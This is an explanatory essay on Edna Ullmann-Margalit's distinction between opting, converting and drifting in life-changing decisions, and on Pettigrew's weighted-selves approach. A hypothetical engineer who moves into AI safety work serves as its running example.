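# Opting, Converting and Drifting: How People Make Life-Changing Decisions, and How They Enter and Leave AI Safety Work

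## What makes a decision "big"?

Someone who emigrates, takes religious vows or has a child may come to care about different things, and may then judge the decision by standards she did not have when she made it. Edna Ullmann-Margalit, a philosopher at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, used the term "big decisions" for choices that change a person's central values and that the person cannot undo. She argued that the usual theory of rational choice has trouble with them because it judges a choice by the preferences the chooser already has.

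She used the word "opting" for knowingly making such a decision. She distinguished it from converting, in which a conviction takes hold and the old life stops looking like a real alternative, and drifting, in which a person's life changes through steps that each seemed minor. Her examples include a king who abdicates and a gifted student who must give up either the piano or physics. These terms may also fit people who leave one career for AI safety work, which aims to reduce the dangers of advanced AI, and people who later leave that work.

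### Expected utility and its fixed preferences

In the theory that Ullmann-Margalit had in mind, the rational act is the one with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, you give each possible outcome a number for how strongly you prefer it (its utility), multiply that number by the probability of the outcome if you do the act, and add up the results.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. She puts the chance of rain at 0.6. Carrying the umbrella and staying dry is worth 5 to her, getting wet is worth 0, and walking dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it has an expected value of (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4, so she should take it. The entry then changes the distances between the utilities while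 keeping the outcomes in the same order, and with these new utilities she should leave the umbrella behind.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First values: take umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| First values: leave umbrella | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Second values: take umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second values: leave umbrella | 2 | 8 | 4.4 |

The encyclopedia uses the pair to show that what a person should do depends on the strength of her preferences as well as their order. The same numbers can also illustrate a change in preferences. Suppose the walker set out with the first values and the walk itself gave her the second. Taking the umbrella was then right by the values she started with but wrong by the values she ended with, although she made no mistake about the weather or the arithmetic.

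Nobody expects a walk to change their preferences, so the calculation can assume that the chooser's preferences stay fixed between the choice and its results. Sometimes preferences change simply because time passes. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog imagines a man who loves Disney World and considers buying a pass that will become valid when he turns 80. In a major life decision, though, the choice itself causes the change. Before having a child, the same essay points out, a person may prefer childlessness to being a parent who never quite bonds with the child. Once she is that parent, she may prefer her situation to having no child.

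There is some evidence that choices shift values in this way. Cardiff University's *Choosing for changing selves I* cites research by the social psychologist Anat Bardi, which suggests that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they have joined. This is better evidence that a choice can shift someone's values than that it can make them a different person.

### Small, medium and big

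In the essay *Opting* (1984/85), Ullmann-Margalit proposed that decision theory covers middle-sized decisions, and that very small and very large ones need separate treatment. She compared the theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails at both extremes, where physicists need other laws.

*Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (Oxford University Press, 2021) uses grocery shopping to illustrate small, medium and big decisions. Taking one box of corn flakes from a row of identical boxes is a small decision. Planning the week's list is a medium one, because the shopper has stable tastes and a budget and can weigh one against the other. A big decision would be whether to acquire the whole outlook on food of a friend from another culture, including her tastes, beliefs and habits, if that were possible. The shopper would have to judge the change by the tastes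 it would remove.

A decision is "small" here when the chooser has no more reason to take one option than another, however important the decision is. Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser had analyzed such cases in "Picking and Choosing" (*Social Research*, Winter 1977). The paper distinguishes choosing, which is taking an option for a reason, from picking, which is taking one of several options without a reason to prefer it to the others. Their standard example is a shopper facing a row of identical cans on a supermarket shelf, who would waste her time by looking for the right one.

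In *Changing one's mind* (2020), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem sorts Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's cases by how the reasons run out. The cans really are alike. The two doors look alike, but one of them hides a treasure and the person choosing cannot tell which. The hotels differ in ways a traveller could look into, but comparing them would take more effort than it is worth. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser held that picking is rational in all of these cases. They also noticed that people often break the tie with a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can. In his review of *Normal Rationality*, Richard Pettigrew draws out the consequence for economists who infer preferences from behaviour, which is that a shopper can take the left-hand can every time without preferring it.

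Near the end of the paper, Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser suggest more boldly that picking may be what "underlies the very core of our being what we are". A person would then have taken up her deepest commitments as she picks a soup can, without a reason to favour them over their rivals. Ben-Menahem regards this brief suggestion as the crux of the paper. It fits awkwardly with the paper's own definition, because picking requires that the reasons be balanced or hidden, and someone torn between two lives usually has plenty of visible reasons on both sides. But she may lack a way of weighing them that will still hold after she has decided. When Ullmann-Margalit returned to the subject, she placed these decisions at the opposite end of the scale from picking and gave them their own name.

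### The four marks of opting

*Opting* deals only with personal decisions. Ullmann-Margalit leaves out decisions that mainly affect other people's lives, such as a head of government going to war or a judge passing a death sentence. She also leaves out turning points that simply happen to someone, such as an accident or a call-up to the army. She then gives four marks of a big decision. She lists her examples separately and declines to analyse them, because whether a case counts depends on how the person saw it at the time. Matching examples to marks therefore takes some guesswork.

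An opting decision transforms the person who makes it. Ullmann-Margalit meant an abrupt break in a person's beliefs and desires, rather than the slight changes that every choice brings and that add up as people grow older. For example, the socialist Zionists who left everything behind and came to Palestine in the 1920s did so in order to become the "New Jews of their ideals."

Ullmann-Margalit called the beliefs and desires by which one judges a person's choices reasonable or unreasonable that person's rationality base. The change she had in mind is in how the person comes to assign probabilities and utilities. The person notices different things and takes different things as evidence, and nobody could have worked out the new pattern from the old one. Ullmann-Margalit likened this to a gestalt switch, in which the background of a picture suddenly becomes its figure. Learning a new fact, such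 as a weather forecast, does not count, because decision theorists since Richard Jeffrey have had methods for deriving the new probabilities from the old ones plus the news. Nor must the person give up her principles of rationality, since she may go on maximising expected utility.

An opting decision is also irrevocable. People can repair most of what they do by apologising, paying compensation, or going back. After opting, the way back is closed or prohibitively difficult, as it was for those who defected from the Eastern bloc during the Cold War. Ullmann-Margalit also argues that going back may not even make sense, because the decision has changed the person who would be going back. This seems to prove too much. If it works, every transforming decision is irrevocable by definition, and irrevocability adds nothing to transformation. Irrevocability is a separate feature only if it concerns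 how hard it is to go back, which is a matter of degree. Plenty of emigrants move home after a few years, and an engineer who has changed fields can often change again. Ullmann-Margalit partly concedes the point when she writes that opting may differ from ordinary decisions "perhaps just in degree".

The third mark of a big decision is awareness. The person must believe that she has a genuine choice between at least two viable alternatives, and that the decision will change her core and cannot be taken back. Edward VIII presumably believed all this when he agonised over whether to give up the throne for the woman he loved. Someone who doesn't believe she has a genuine choice is converting, and someone who doesn't believe the decision will change her core irrevocably is drifting.

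The last mark of opting is that one rejected option remains part of the person's life story, whereas a biographer could leave out the options rejected in an ordinary choice. The student who gave up the piano for physics may go on measuring her career against the concerts she never played. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit called this the "shadow presence" of the rejected option; in the later version, which Ben-Menahem quotes, "the choice not made casts a lingering shadow". She allowed that this mark might follow from the other three.

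A big decision can be between two new lives, as when the student chooses between music and physics, or between a new life and carrying on as before, as in most mid-career changes. In the second case, even refusing has an effect, because the person returns to her old life knowing what she declined. Ullmann-Margalit thought that many people might get through life without ever opting, though she saw nothing abnormal in those who do.

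### From the Berlin essay to *Normal Rationality*

*Opting* appeared in the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg, an institute for advanced study in Berlin. Ullmann-Margalit traced some of its ideas to conversations with Morgenbesser in Jerusalem the summer before. She then published nothing on the subject for about twenty years. Her nineteen-page discussion paper, *Big Decisions* (2005), came out at the Hebrew University, and the Royal Institute of Philosophy published the article, *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006), the year after. She dedicated it to Morgenbesser, who had died in 2004. The article keeps the comparison with Newton almost word for word, but converting and drifting have moved into the title.

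Perhaps Ullmann-Margalit's best example is in a note to the 2006 article. A man hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring as he had feared, and was happy. She called him Old Person before the decision and New Person after it. Old Person did not want the preferences that New Person had and approved of. When considering whether he decided rightly, she asked who is posing the question and on whose behalf someone would answer it. Both labels refer to one human being, and she preferred to speak of "personality identity" rather than personal identity, the subject of Derek Parfit's work on rationality over time.

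Ullmann-Margalit died in 2010, as her co-author Cass Sunstein notes in *Where Do Norms Come From?*. Sunstein and Avishai Margalit collected her essays in *Normal Rationality* (2017), which begins with "Picking and Choosing" and includes "Big Decisions". Pettigrew thought "Big Decisions" was the highlight of the book. Psychologists have since taken up the subject. The Max Planck Society's *How people make life's biggest decisions* (2025) describes a framework for studying choices such as emigrating, quitting a job or ending a long relationship, which reshape people's identities, often irreversibly.

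### Paul's transformative experience

By the time the collection appeared, many philosophers knew the problem from L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes two kinds of change that Paul's cases combine. In an epistemic transformation, a person learns what something is like, which she could not have known without going through it; tasting Vegemite for the first time is a minor instance. In a personal transformation, her core preferences and goals change. Having a child, on Paul's account, does both. Her distinctive claim rests on the epistemic half: people who do not know what parenthood will be like for them cannot put a value on it, and so cannot include it in a calculation. Ullmann-Margalit's problem would remain even if they knew. The man who feared becoming boring predicted his future quite accurately,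 but he would judge that future by different standards once he reached it. The two accounts overlap, since Ullmann-Margalit also wrote that nobody can tell beforehand what the new outlook will feel like, and Ruth Chang, in *Transformative Choices* (2015), calls Paul's point about changed preferences essentially the same as Ullmann-Margalit's central one. But the difference in emphasis affects how well each account withstands objections. Chang argues that would-be parents can learn enough from similar experiences and from the reports of people like themselves to give parenthood at least a rough value. This is a serious difficulty for Paul's epistemic claim but a much smaller one for Ullmann-Margalit's argument, because the people who give those reports have already changed. Chang rejects Ullmann-Margalit's argument as well, but on other grounds.

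## How do opting, converting and drifting differ?

Ullmann-Margalit's puzzle concerns people who see a big decision coming and want to make it well. But many people whose lives change deeply feel there is nothing to decide, or notice the change only years later. Ullmann-Margalit sorted these cases by what the person believes at the time, so two people can do the same thing and belong to different modes.

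### Two beliefs

An opter believes that she has a real choice and that it will change her permanently. A convert also expects a permanent change, but she doesn't see herself as choosing, because only one life looks possible to her. Ullmann-Margalit added that an opter can still see the good in the life she leaves, whereas a convert judges her old life "wrong or wicked". The two differences probably go together, since it is hard to regard a life as a viable alternative once you think it wicked.

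Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy, when he went to live among the peasants, and the Apostles, when they left their families to follow Jesus, were converts rather than opters. But conversion need not involve religion. In the notes to *Big Decisions* she mentions conversions into and out of communism, citing the memoirs of Whittaker Chambers and Arthur Koestler, and takes a longer list from William James that includes love, ambition and revenge. She also borrows the term "counter-conversion" for a conversion away from religion, which fits someone who loses faith in a cause equally well.

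A drifter has only the first belief. She knows that she is making decisions, but none of them strikes her as big, and she sees how much they mattered only when she looks back. Ullmann-Margalit drew on the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who had described how a series of growing commitments can lock people into a career or a marriage that they never definitely decided on. Janis and Mann also reported a study of lawbreakers, who often arrived at a life of crime in the same way. Ullmann-Margalit illustrated the difference between drifting and opting with two fictional characters who have ruinous affairs with officers. She thought that Effi Briest drifted into hers and that Anna Karenina opted for hers.

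When Ullmann-Margalit described opting, she set aside the slight changes that add up as people grow older, but this definition of drifting also covers slight changes that add up. Commitment seems to separate the two. She describes the drifter's early step as a first commitment that leads down a road with no way back, and someone whose tastes mellow over thirty years takes no such step. The drifter's steps are hard to undo as a series, though each may be easy to undo when she takes it.

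Opting, converting and drifting differ in whether a person believes she has a choice and whether she believes something important is happening. These two beliefs allow a fourth combination, which Ullmann-Margalit didn't name, in which the person holds neither. For example, a firm might move an employee to another office, and ten years later she might turn out to have become a different sort of person there. Ullmann-Margalit may not have named this case because it is close to the accidents and call-ups she left out of her discussion.

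### One engineer, three histories

Imagine a software engineer with a well-paid job at a payments company. Five years later she works for an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, for about half the salary. She cares about different things now, and she would not want her old priorities back. She could have got there in at least three ways.

In the first history, she opts. The organisation offers her a post and gives her two weeks to answer. She likes her present job and expects a promotion, but thinks the new work may matter a good deal more. She talks to people who have made the same move and notices that they no longer find her company's problems interesting. She suspects the same will happen to her, and that after a few years she won't want to go back or easily find a way to. She writes out the case for each side, which doesn't settle the matter, and accepts. Years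 later, when a former colleague's start-up sells for a large sum, she works out what she would have been doing by now.

In the second case, nobody offers her anything. She reads an argument that people may lose control of AI systems more capable than they are, and spends a month looking for the mistake in it without finding one. Then, in a meeting about the colour of a checkout button, she realises she cannot go on doing this, and she resigns without another job lined up. When friends ask how she decided, she tells them there was nothing to decide. She finds it hard to explain why she ever cared about payment systems. She has converted, but it is a separate question whether the argument gave her a reason to change or only set off the change.

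In the third, a colleague invites her to an evening reading course, and she goes out of curiosity. The course leads to a weekend project, which she enjoys. Someone on the project suggests a three-month fellowship, and her employer grants her unpaid leave. In the last week, the fellowship's hosts offer her a post. Accepting seems obvious by then, because she likes the people and has half-finished work there. This is drifting, because she had a sensible reason for each step and could have said no, but never asked herself whether she wanted to become someone with different priorities.

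A manager who saw only the resignation letter could not tell the first engineer from the second. Ullmann-Margalit noted more generally that opting and converting can look much alike to a spectator, although they feel quite different to the person concerned.

The third engineer also resembles someone who deliberately breaks a big decision into small steps. Ullmann-Margalit and Sunstein (1999), in *Second-Order Decisions*, recommended small, reversible steps to people who lack reliable information and fear bad consequences they cannot foresee. But unlike someone who follows that advice, the drifting engineer doesn't know from the start that the decision is big.

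### Five points of comparison

The table below compares opting, converting and drifting. The first two rows follow from Ullmann-Margalit's definitions. The other three describe typical cases and are based partly on her remarks and partly on inferences from them.

| | Opting | Converting | Drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does she know that she is making a big decision? | Yes | She knows that the change is big but does not see it as a decision | She knows that she is making decisions but does not see them as big |
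| Does the alternative look live? | Yes | No | Yes, but at each step it is only the option of skipping that step |
| Is the change sudden or gradual? | The decision is sudden; her values may follow slowly | Often sudden, sometimes after long preparation | Gradual |
| Is there a moment that she can date? | Yes, the day she decided | Often, the day the conviction came | No, though she may pick one out afterwards |
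| Does the rejected life stay with her? | Yes, as something to measure her life against | Yes, as something she condemns | Seldom, because she never knowingly turned it down |

The row on speed is the least certain. Ullmann-Margalit wrote that opting involves an abrupt break in a person's beliefs and desires, but her definition requires only an abrupt decision. Chang distinguishes choices that transform a person through a later event or process from choices that transform a person by being made. A cadet's military training may change her long after she enlists. A Hollywood plastic surgeon who gives up her wealth to volunteer in a war zone may already have changed in choosing to go. Chang also allows for mixed cases, and she places Ullmann-Margalit's big decisions in the first group. If she is right about that, the first engineer may go on judging the work by her old standards for a year after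 she signs her contract.

The order of events may therefore distinguish the three better than their speed does. An opter decides first and her values change afterwards, while a convert resigns because her values have already changed. For a drifter the two alternate, since each step shifts her values a little, which makes the next step look natural. Cardiff University cites research showing that emigrants' values move towards those of the people around them, which suggests one way this could happen. However, an emigrant's whole social environment changes at once, and the engineer on a weekend project has changed only a small part of hers, so the effect on her is likely to be weaker or slower.

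The order also affects Ullmann-Margalit's question about Old Person and New Person. The first engineer is still Old Person when she decides, so she is choosing for someone with different standards. The second is already New Person when she resigns, and the decision is easy by her new standards. The third is somewhere in between by the time of the fellowship, and it would be hard to identify the step at which her standards changed.

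A proposal about why big decisions hurt may explain the last row, where the rejected life weighs most on opters. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) first question three other explanations, using the example of Penelope, who cannot decide whether to wait for Odysseus or marry one of her suitors. They doubt that the calculation is too hard for her, because she has two options and few considerations, and people happily solve much harder puzzles. High stakes alone don't explain her difficulty either, because a person facing two identical doors simply picks one, however much gold is behind the right one. The third explanation is that people's ordinary way of choosing fails when the options are too different to compare. But it should then also fail for imagined choices, and most participants in an earlier study with L. A. Paul greatly enjoyed imagining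 outlandish choices that would alter their lives.

McCoy and Ullman think a real choice may hurt because it closes off a possible future for good, and people value having several futures open. If they are right, the convert suffers less because she no longer wants the future she is closing off, and the drifter suffers less because she doesn't notice she is closing one off. This is a hypothesis, and the study they rely on was about imagined choices. But the hypothesis fits the first engineer, who still thinks about the career she gave up even though she doesn't regret her decision.

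### When the mode changes

Real histories rarely fit one category as neatly as the engineer's three do. Suppose that in the last week of the fellowship her sister points out that she has talked about nothing but AI for months, and that if she takes the post she won't be coming back. Once the engineer sees that this is true, she has both of the opter's beliefs, so she is no longer drifting and faces an opting decision.

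Unlike the first engineer, though, she reaches the end of her fellowship with AI safety as the default, and returning to her old job would be the change. Months of small steps have also altered the standards she will use to compare the two. She might have answered the same question differently before the reading course, and neither answer would involve a mistake in reasoning.

Ullmann-Margalit thought that drifting can sometimes be called self-deception when an informed spectator would see the situation as calling for opting. An engineer who had no reason to expect that an evening course would change her life has not deceived herself, but she probably has if she has given up her flat, let her professional contacts lapse and still tells her parents that she is only trying out the new work.

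A conversion can also come before a deliberate choice. Instead of resigning, the second engineer might come out of that month convinced that the dangers of AI matter more than anything else she could work on, then spend half a year considering whether to retrain or to stay in her job and donate part of her salary. This may be an ordinary choice, because both plans serve the values she now has and she can compare them by asking which would do more good. She is opting only if she expects the move itself to change her again.

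Ben-Menahem describes a similar sequence in the opposite direction, away from a faith. A teenager sees her mother secretly eating on a holy fast day. The sight may start a doubt, though it is not an argument against religion, and the doubt leads to a train of thought and finally to a decision that she has reasons for. An event began the change and reasoning finished it, so calling the whole episode either a conversion or a choice would leave out part of what happened.

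A person can also convert to a religion without converting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. She points out that Heinrich Heine and Gustav Mahler, who were born Jewish, became Christians to remove obstacles to their careers, and that Abraham Mendelssohn, the composer's father, did so to give his children more opportunities. In her terms, they may have made an ordinary decision or, in some cases, opted. Similarly, an engineer might join an AI safety organisation because the technical problems are good, without sharing their colleagues' conviction.

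The hardest case to classify is an opter who later describes her decision as a conversion. After ten years, the first engineer may say that she read about the dangers of AI and had to act, leaving out her two weeks of doubt. Perhaps she omits them because the story is better without them, or because her new values make it seem that she could never have kept the old job. She still opted by Ullmann-Margalit's test, which depends on what she believed at the time, but anyone who hears only her later account will take her for a converter.

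The case is harder to classify if she did the editing before she decided. Ullmann-Margalit speculated that people find pure opting hard to face, and sometimes escape it by directing their attention so that one option comes to look inevitable. Suppose the engineer spends her two weeks reading only things that support the move and avoiding the colleagues who would argue against it. By the last day she sincerely believes she has no choice. On a strict reading of the definition she has converted, since she no longer believes she has a genuine choice. But she brought this about herself, while she still had the choice, and it seems wrong to group her with someone surprised by a conviction. Ullmann-Margalit says such a situation "verges on conversion", which leaves the question open. One could reasonably say that she opted at the start of the two weeks, when she decided what to read.

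People can also make a settled preference look like deliberation. In a note to *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit repeats a story about Phoebe Ellsworth, a psychologist who was considering a post at another university. Halfway through a balance sheet of the kind Janis recommended, Ellsworth saw that it was "not coming out right" and decided she had to find more pluses for the other side. The finished sheet would have looked like the record of an open decision, so written deliberation is weak evidence of opting. Her preference doesn't make her a convert, since a person can strongly prefer one option without feeling that she has no alternative.

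These cases bear on whether the modes are separate kinds or stages of a single process. A person cannot be in two modes at once about the same decision, because she cannot both believe and not believe that she has a genuine choice. This assumes that beliefs are all or nothing, however, and someone may half believe that she could still go back. Over several years, a person can easily pass through two or all three modes.

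Radical change does have regular stages in at least one theory. Ben-Menahem describes the view of Menachem Fisch, a philosopher who has written mainly about science. According to Fisch, something from outside must first unsettle a person's framework of beliefs and norms. The person then becomes ambivalent and less committed to the old framework, and can eventually compare it with a new one by reasoning. Applied to careers, this would suggest that a chance meeting or an article comes first, then a period when both lives seem possible, and then a settled commitment.

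Ben-Menahem agrees that outside triggers can help but denies that change requires one. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the fact that a body's resistance to acceleration always matches its response to gravity, a puzzle that had been present in Newton's mechanics for some 250 years. Ben-Menahem knows of no outside event that prompted him to take it up. The example comes from physics, so it tells us little directly about careers, but it does count against a fixed first stage. The engineer's doubts might begin in her own work, years before she hears of AI safety. Her period of ambivalence could end in opting, in conversion or in her staying where she is. The modes are best treated as descriptions of how someone sees her situation at a given point, and describing a long career change may take several of them.

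### Job changes that leave values alone

Most job changes are not cases of opting, converting or drifting. An engineer who moves to a rival company for more money and a shorter commute compares the two jobs by things she already cares about and will go on caring about. In the terms Oxford University Press uses, she weighs her options within a mindset, whereas a big decision may change the mindset itself.

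The visible size of a change is a poor guide to whether someone is opting, converting or drifting. Ullmann-Margalit said she did not have style of life or standard of living in mind. Halving the engineer's salary would change where she lives and what she eats, but it might not change what she values.

Asking how hard the decision was doesn't help either. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, describes choices that are difficult because the stakes are high and the person's values clash. An engineer who must choose between a better post abroad and living near her sick father faces such a choice, but she may come out of it with the same values. Ullmann-Margalit argued that rational choice theory can't easily account for even this kind of difficulty, because if the aim is to maximise some value, only the calculation can be hard. Big decisions pose a further problem for the theory,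 and they aren't always difficult. McCoy and Ullman note that becoming a parent certainly transforms people, but that many of them don't find it a hard decision.

So moving into AI safety work is not a big decision in itself. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *The Psychology of Life's Most Important Decisions*, the psychologist Shahar Hechtlinger says that decisions such as making a big career change, moving to another country or becoming a parent can often change what it is like to be you. That allows for exceptions. A fourth engineer, who has always cared about making critical systems reliable, could take a post at the same testing organisation, do it well for four years and leave for a company that makes hospital software, with her priorities unchanged.

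A person can also be wrong about which sort of decision she is making. For Ullmann-Margalit, a decision counts as opting only if it is a turning point and the person believes it is one. Someone may agonise for months over a move that she expects to remake her, and find a few years later that her outlook hasn't changed. She was not opting, though she couldn't have known that beforehand. The fourth engineer could be wrong in the opposite way. If she had stayed for ten years instead of four, she might have come to find hospital software as hard to care about as the second engineer found payment systems. What she took for an ordinary job change would then have been the first step of a drift.

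## Can a person who opts have good reasons for the choice?

The engineer who had two weeks to answer a job offer did what a careful person would do. On Ullmann-Margalit's view, however careful she was, she could not have chosen rationally in the decision theorists' sense, because she had to judge her options by standards that one of those options would replace.

### The argument from discontinuity

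Ullmann-Margalit took her account of rational choice from the social theorist Jon Elster. On this account, an action is rational if it is the best way for a person to satisfy all her desires, given her beliefs. Her desires must be consistent with one another, as must her beliefs, and she must have gathered a sensible amount of evidence for those beliefs. Ullmann-Margalit had heard of evidence that people are more slapdash about big decisions than ordinary ones, even though more is at stake, but she didn't know how good the evidence was. Some of the people she asked thought it wrong even to try to make big decisions rationally, because such decisions call for instinct.

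She set these points aside and imagined an opter who does everything right. He is conscientious and well informed, his desires are consistent, and he considers what he expects his life to be like on each path. Nobody could do better. The trouble appears some time after he has opted, and the argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Whether a choice is rational for a person depends on her rationality base, that is, on her beliefs and desires.
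2. Opting gives her a new rationality base, which she could not have worked out from the old one.
3. The old base and the new one may rank the same options in opposite orders, although each is consistent and well informed.
4. To decide which ranking counts, one has to judge by some rationality base, and the only candidates are the one she had before and the one she has after.
5. So there may be no verdict on her choice that she would have to accept both before and after making it.

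The man who feared becoming a "boring" parent, and was happy once he had become one, shows how two consistent outlooks can disagree.

In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit suggested that second-order preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, were crucial to making sense of the man's story. They don't settle the disagreement between Old Person and New Person, though they seem to express a person's more considered view of how he wants to be. His second-order preferences changed along with the others, so Old Person disapproved of the outlook that New Person approved of.

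His happiness does not prove that he was right to have the child. Old Person could have foreseen that happiness and still not wanted it, much as someone might refuse a drug that would make him content with a life he thinks small. And if he had stayed childless, he would presumably have gone on believing that he had had a lucky escape, so he would have approved of either choice after making it.

The problem is harder because, as Ullmann-Margalit writes in the 1984/85 essay, the new rationality base is "unknown and unknowable". In a later passage that Ben-Menahem quotes, she calls opting "a gamble on one's future self".

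Decision theorists have tools for making choices under ignorance. Chang discusses Mike May, who regained partial sight after 43 years of blindness. She suggests that before the operation he could have put a 50% chance on finding sight thrilling, 35% on finding it confusing and depressing, 10% on finding it frightening, and so on, and given each outcome a rough value from his past experience of such feelings. The engineer could similarly put rough probabilities on the different people she might become. But she would still have to value each of those people's lives by her present standards or by theirs, so the conflict between the two would remain.

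Ben-Menahem presents the argument as a kind of paradox, in which we may not be justified in attributing the earlier and later outlooks to the same person. The argument doesn't need such a strong claim. The engineer still has the same memories, debts and sister, and if New Person were a different person, there would be no puzzle about whether the engineer had chosen well for herself. Ullmann-Margalit also argued that nobody can justify a whole framework of reasons from inside it, but that claim applies to conversion at least as much as to opting.

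She didn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, because she held that a choice can be irrational only if there is a rational way to make it. She distinguished three senses of "rational": optimal, reasonable and merely not mad. Her argument was about optimal choice. She left open whether a person could opt reasonably, though she suggested that people divide the decision into smaller steps where they can.

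### Weighing one self against another

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew tries to say what such a person should do. He writes in the preface that he has struggled for more than a decade with whether to adopt a child. He would now dislike having less time for his friends, but he has watched other people become parents and come to value time with their child more than time with their friends. He proposes treating a person whose values change rather like a group whose members disagree. Each "self", meaning the person at a certain time, contributes her own values, and the person decides by a weighted average of them.

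Suppose that by her present values the engineer puts staying at the payments company at 6 and moving at 4. If she moves, her later self will value the new life at 9. If she stays, her values will stay put, so her later self will also value staying at 6. Let *w* be the weight on her present self, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − *w* for her later self. Then:

- Staying = 6*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6
- Moving = 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*

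Moving comes out ahead when 9 − 5*w* is greater than 6, which is when *w* is below 0.6.

| Weight on her present self | Staying | Moving | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | Staying |
| 0.8 | 6 | 5 | Staying |
| 0.6 | 6 | 6 | Tie |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | Moving |
| 0 | 6 | 9 | Moving |

The threshold is above one half because her later self stands to gain more (9 instead of 6) than her present self stands to lose (4 instead of 6). If the gain is small, even a little weight on the present self is enough to rule out the move. In one of Pettigrew's own cases, Aneri must choose between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer for the local council. She values conformity slightly more than self-direction, and the conservation job would suit her as she is. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she knows that people's values tend to adapt to their jobs,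 and once hers had adapted, it would suit her very slightly better than conservation does now. If she puts conservation at 6, police work at 4 now and police work at 6.1 later, she should join the police only if her present self has a weight below about 0.05. Someone who considered only how well each job would eventually fit her would have to tell her to join. If she averages over both selves, she can conclude that a gain of a tenth of a point isn't worth remaking her values.

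The method can also account for uncertainty about whether a person will change. If the engineer moves and her outlook stays the same, the new job will be worth 4 to her throughout. Suppose she gives her two selves equal weight and thinks the work will change her with probability *p*. Moving is then worth 6.5*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds 6 only if *p* is above 0.8. So it can be sensible for her to decline simply because she isn't confident enough that she would come to love the work.

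This answers the fourth step of the argument from discontinuity. A person need not pick the old rationality base or the new one, because there are any number of compromises between them. But the compromise depends on where *w* comes from and on whose views are counted. In the calculation above, the person the engineer would become has no say about staying, since she will never exist if the engineer stays. Suppose she would put the old job at 3, and the engineer counts her view of both options. Staying is then worth 6*w* + 3(1 − *w*), and moving wins whenever *w* is below 0.75. It seems odd to let a merely possible person complain about a life in which she never exists, but the engineer may feel the force of that complaint when she imagines how her present life would look to someone who had left it.

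### What could fix the weight?

A person's later values must count for something, because the simplest rule, which counts only present values, seems to lead to mistakes. Under that rule, the Disney World fan in Oxford University Press's essay would pay a high price for his pass even though he can expect not to want it at 80.

At the other extreme, the engineer could reason that she will be glad she moved and should therefore move. Pettigrew tests this reasoning on a harder case. Deborah wants a baby but is carrying a virus. If she conceives now, the child will have an extremely high chance of developing an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, the risk will be gone. By her present values she should obviously wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love the child and prefer having had that child to any other. She would be glad afterwards, but this does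 nothing to show that she was right not to wait.

The engineer's decision has less serious consequences, and no child would suffer for it. Deborah's case is still a reason not to treat later approval as proof, because the choice itself would produce the approval. Pettigrew returned to this problem in a paper on nudges, which steer people's decisions without forbidding them anything. The paper points out that a person may endorse a nudge afterwards only because it led to an experience that changed her values. Later approval can also give no guidance. Cheragh, another of the book's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above what the novel can meet, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it.

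Perhaps each self should count in proportion to how long it lasts. The engineer may have thirty working years ahead of her and only a year or so before her outlook changes, so her later self would get nearly all the weight and she should move. But by the same rule, she should welcome any lasting change that left her satisfied, including one she would now find repellent. Counting past selves adds another problem. Blandine, also in Pettigrew's book, wanted for years to be a musician, then lost the desire completely and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, she is invited to join a band and offered a place to study physics. If her years of wanting to be a musician count in full, they might favor joining the band, and it is hard to see why she should spend her life on an ambition she no longer has.

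Derek Parfit's view is more promising. He held that a person's concern for her future self may reasonably vary with how closely the two are connected, for example through shared memories, intentions and character traits. On this view, the more the move would change the engineer, the less her later enthusiasm should count now. That explains why one needn't take the drug that brings contentment with a small life. It also creates a bias against every deep change, because deep changes weaken those connections. If Parfit's principle set the engineer's weight on her present self at 0.7, she should stay, and by the same reasoning a great many would-be parents and emigrants should not go ahead.

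The philosopher Arif Ahmed objected to Parfit's idea on the grounds that people who discount their future in this way can be exploited. Roughly, someone whose weights shift over time might pay today to lock in a plan and pay again next year to get out of it, ending up where she began but with less money. Pettigrew replies that being exploitable doesn't make a person irrational. The reply has some force in the engineer's case, since a person who never ran that risk could never change her mind about anything important.

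A deeper worry applies to any rule that favours whichever self is deciding. Suppose the engineer gives the present self a weight of 0.7. Before the decision, moving is worth 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5, less than the 6 for staying, so she should stay. Suppose she moves anyway. New Person is now the present self, and she gives 0.3 to the person she used to be. For her, the new life is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.5. If she puts the old job at 3, it is worth only 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.9. Old Person was right that she should stay and New Person is right that she should have moved, which was the original problem. Pettigrew discusses the instability of such averaged preferences at length. A fixed weight that both selves had to accept would avoid this problem, but one would have to argue for that weight on grounds they share.

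So the weights make the disagreement smaller and more definite, which is useful even though they don't supply the neutral base that Ullmann-Margalit thought was missing. If the engineer is sure that her present self shouldn't count for more than half, she doesn't need an exact figure, because moving comes out ahead at any weight she would accept. If she is torn between 0.5 and 0.7, she knows that she still has to decide how much her present self should count.

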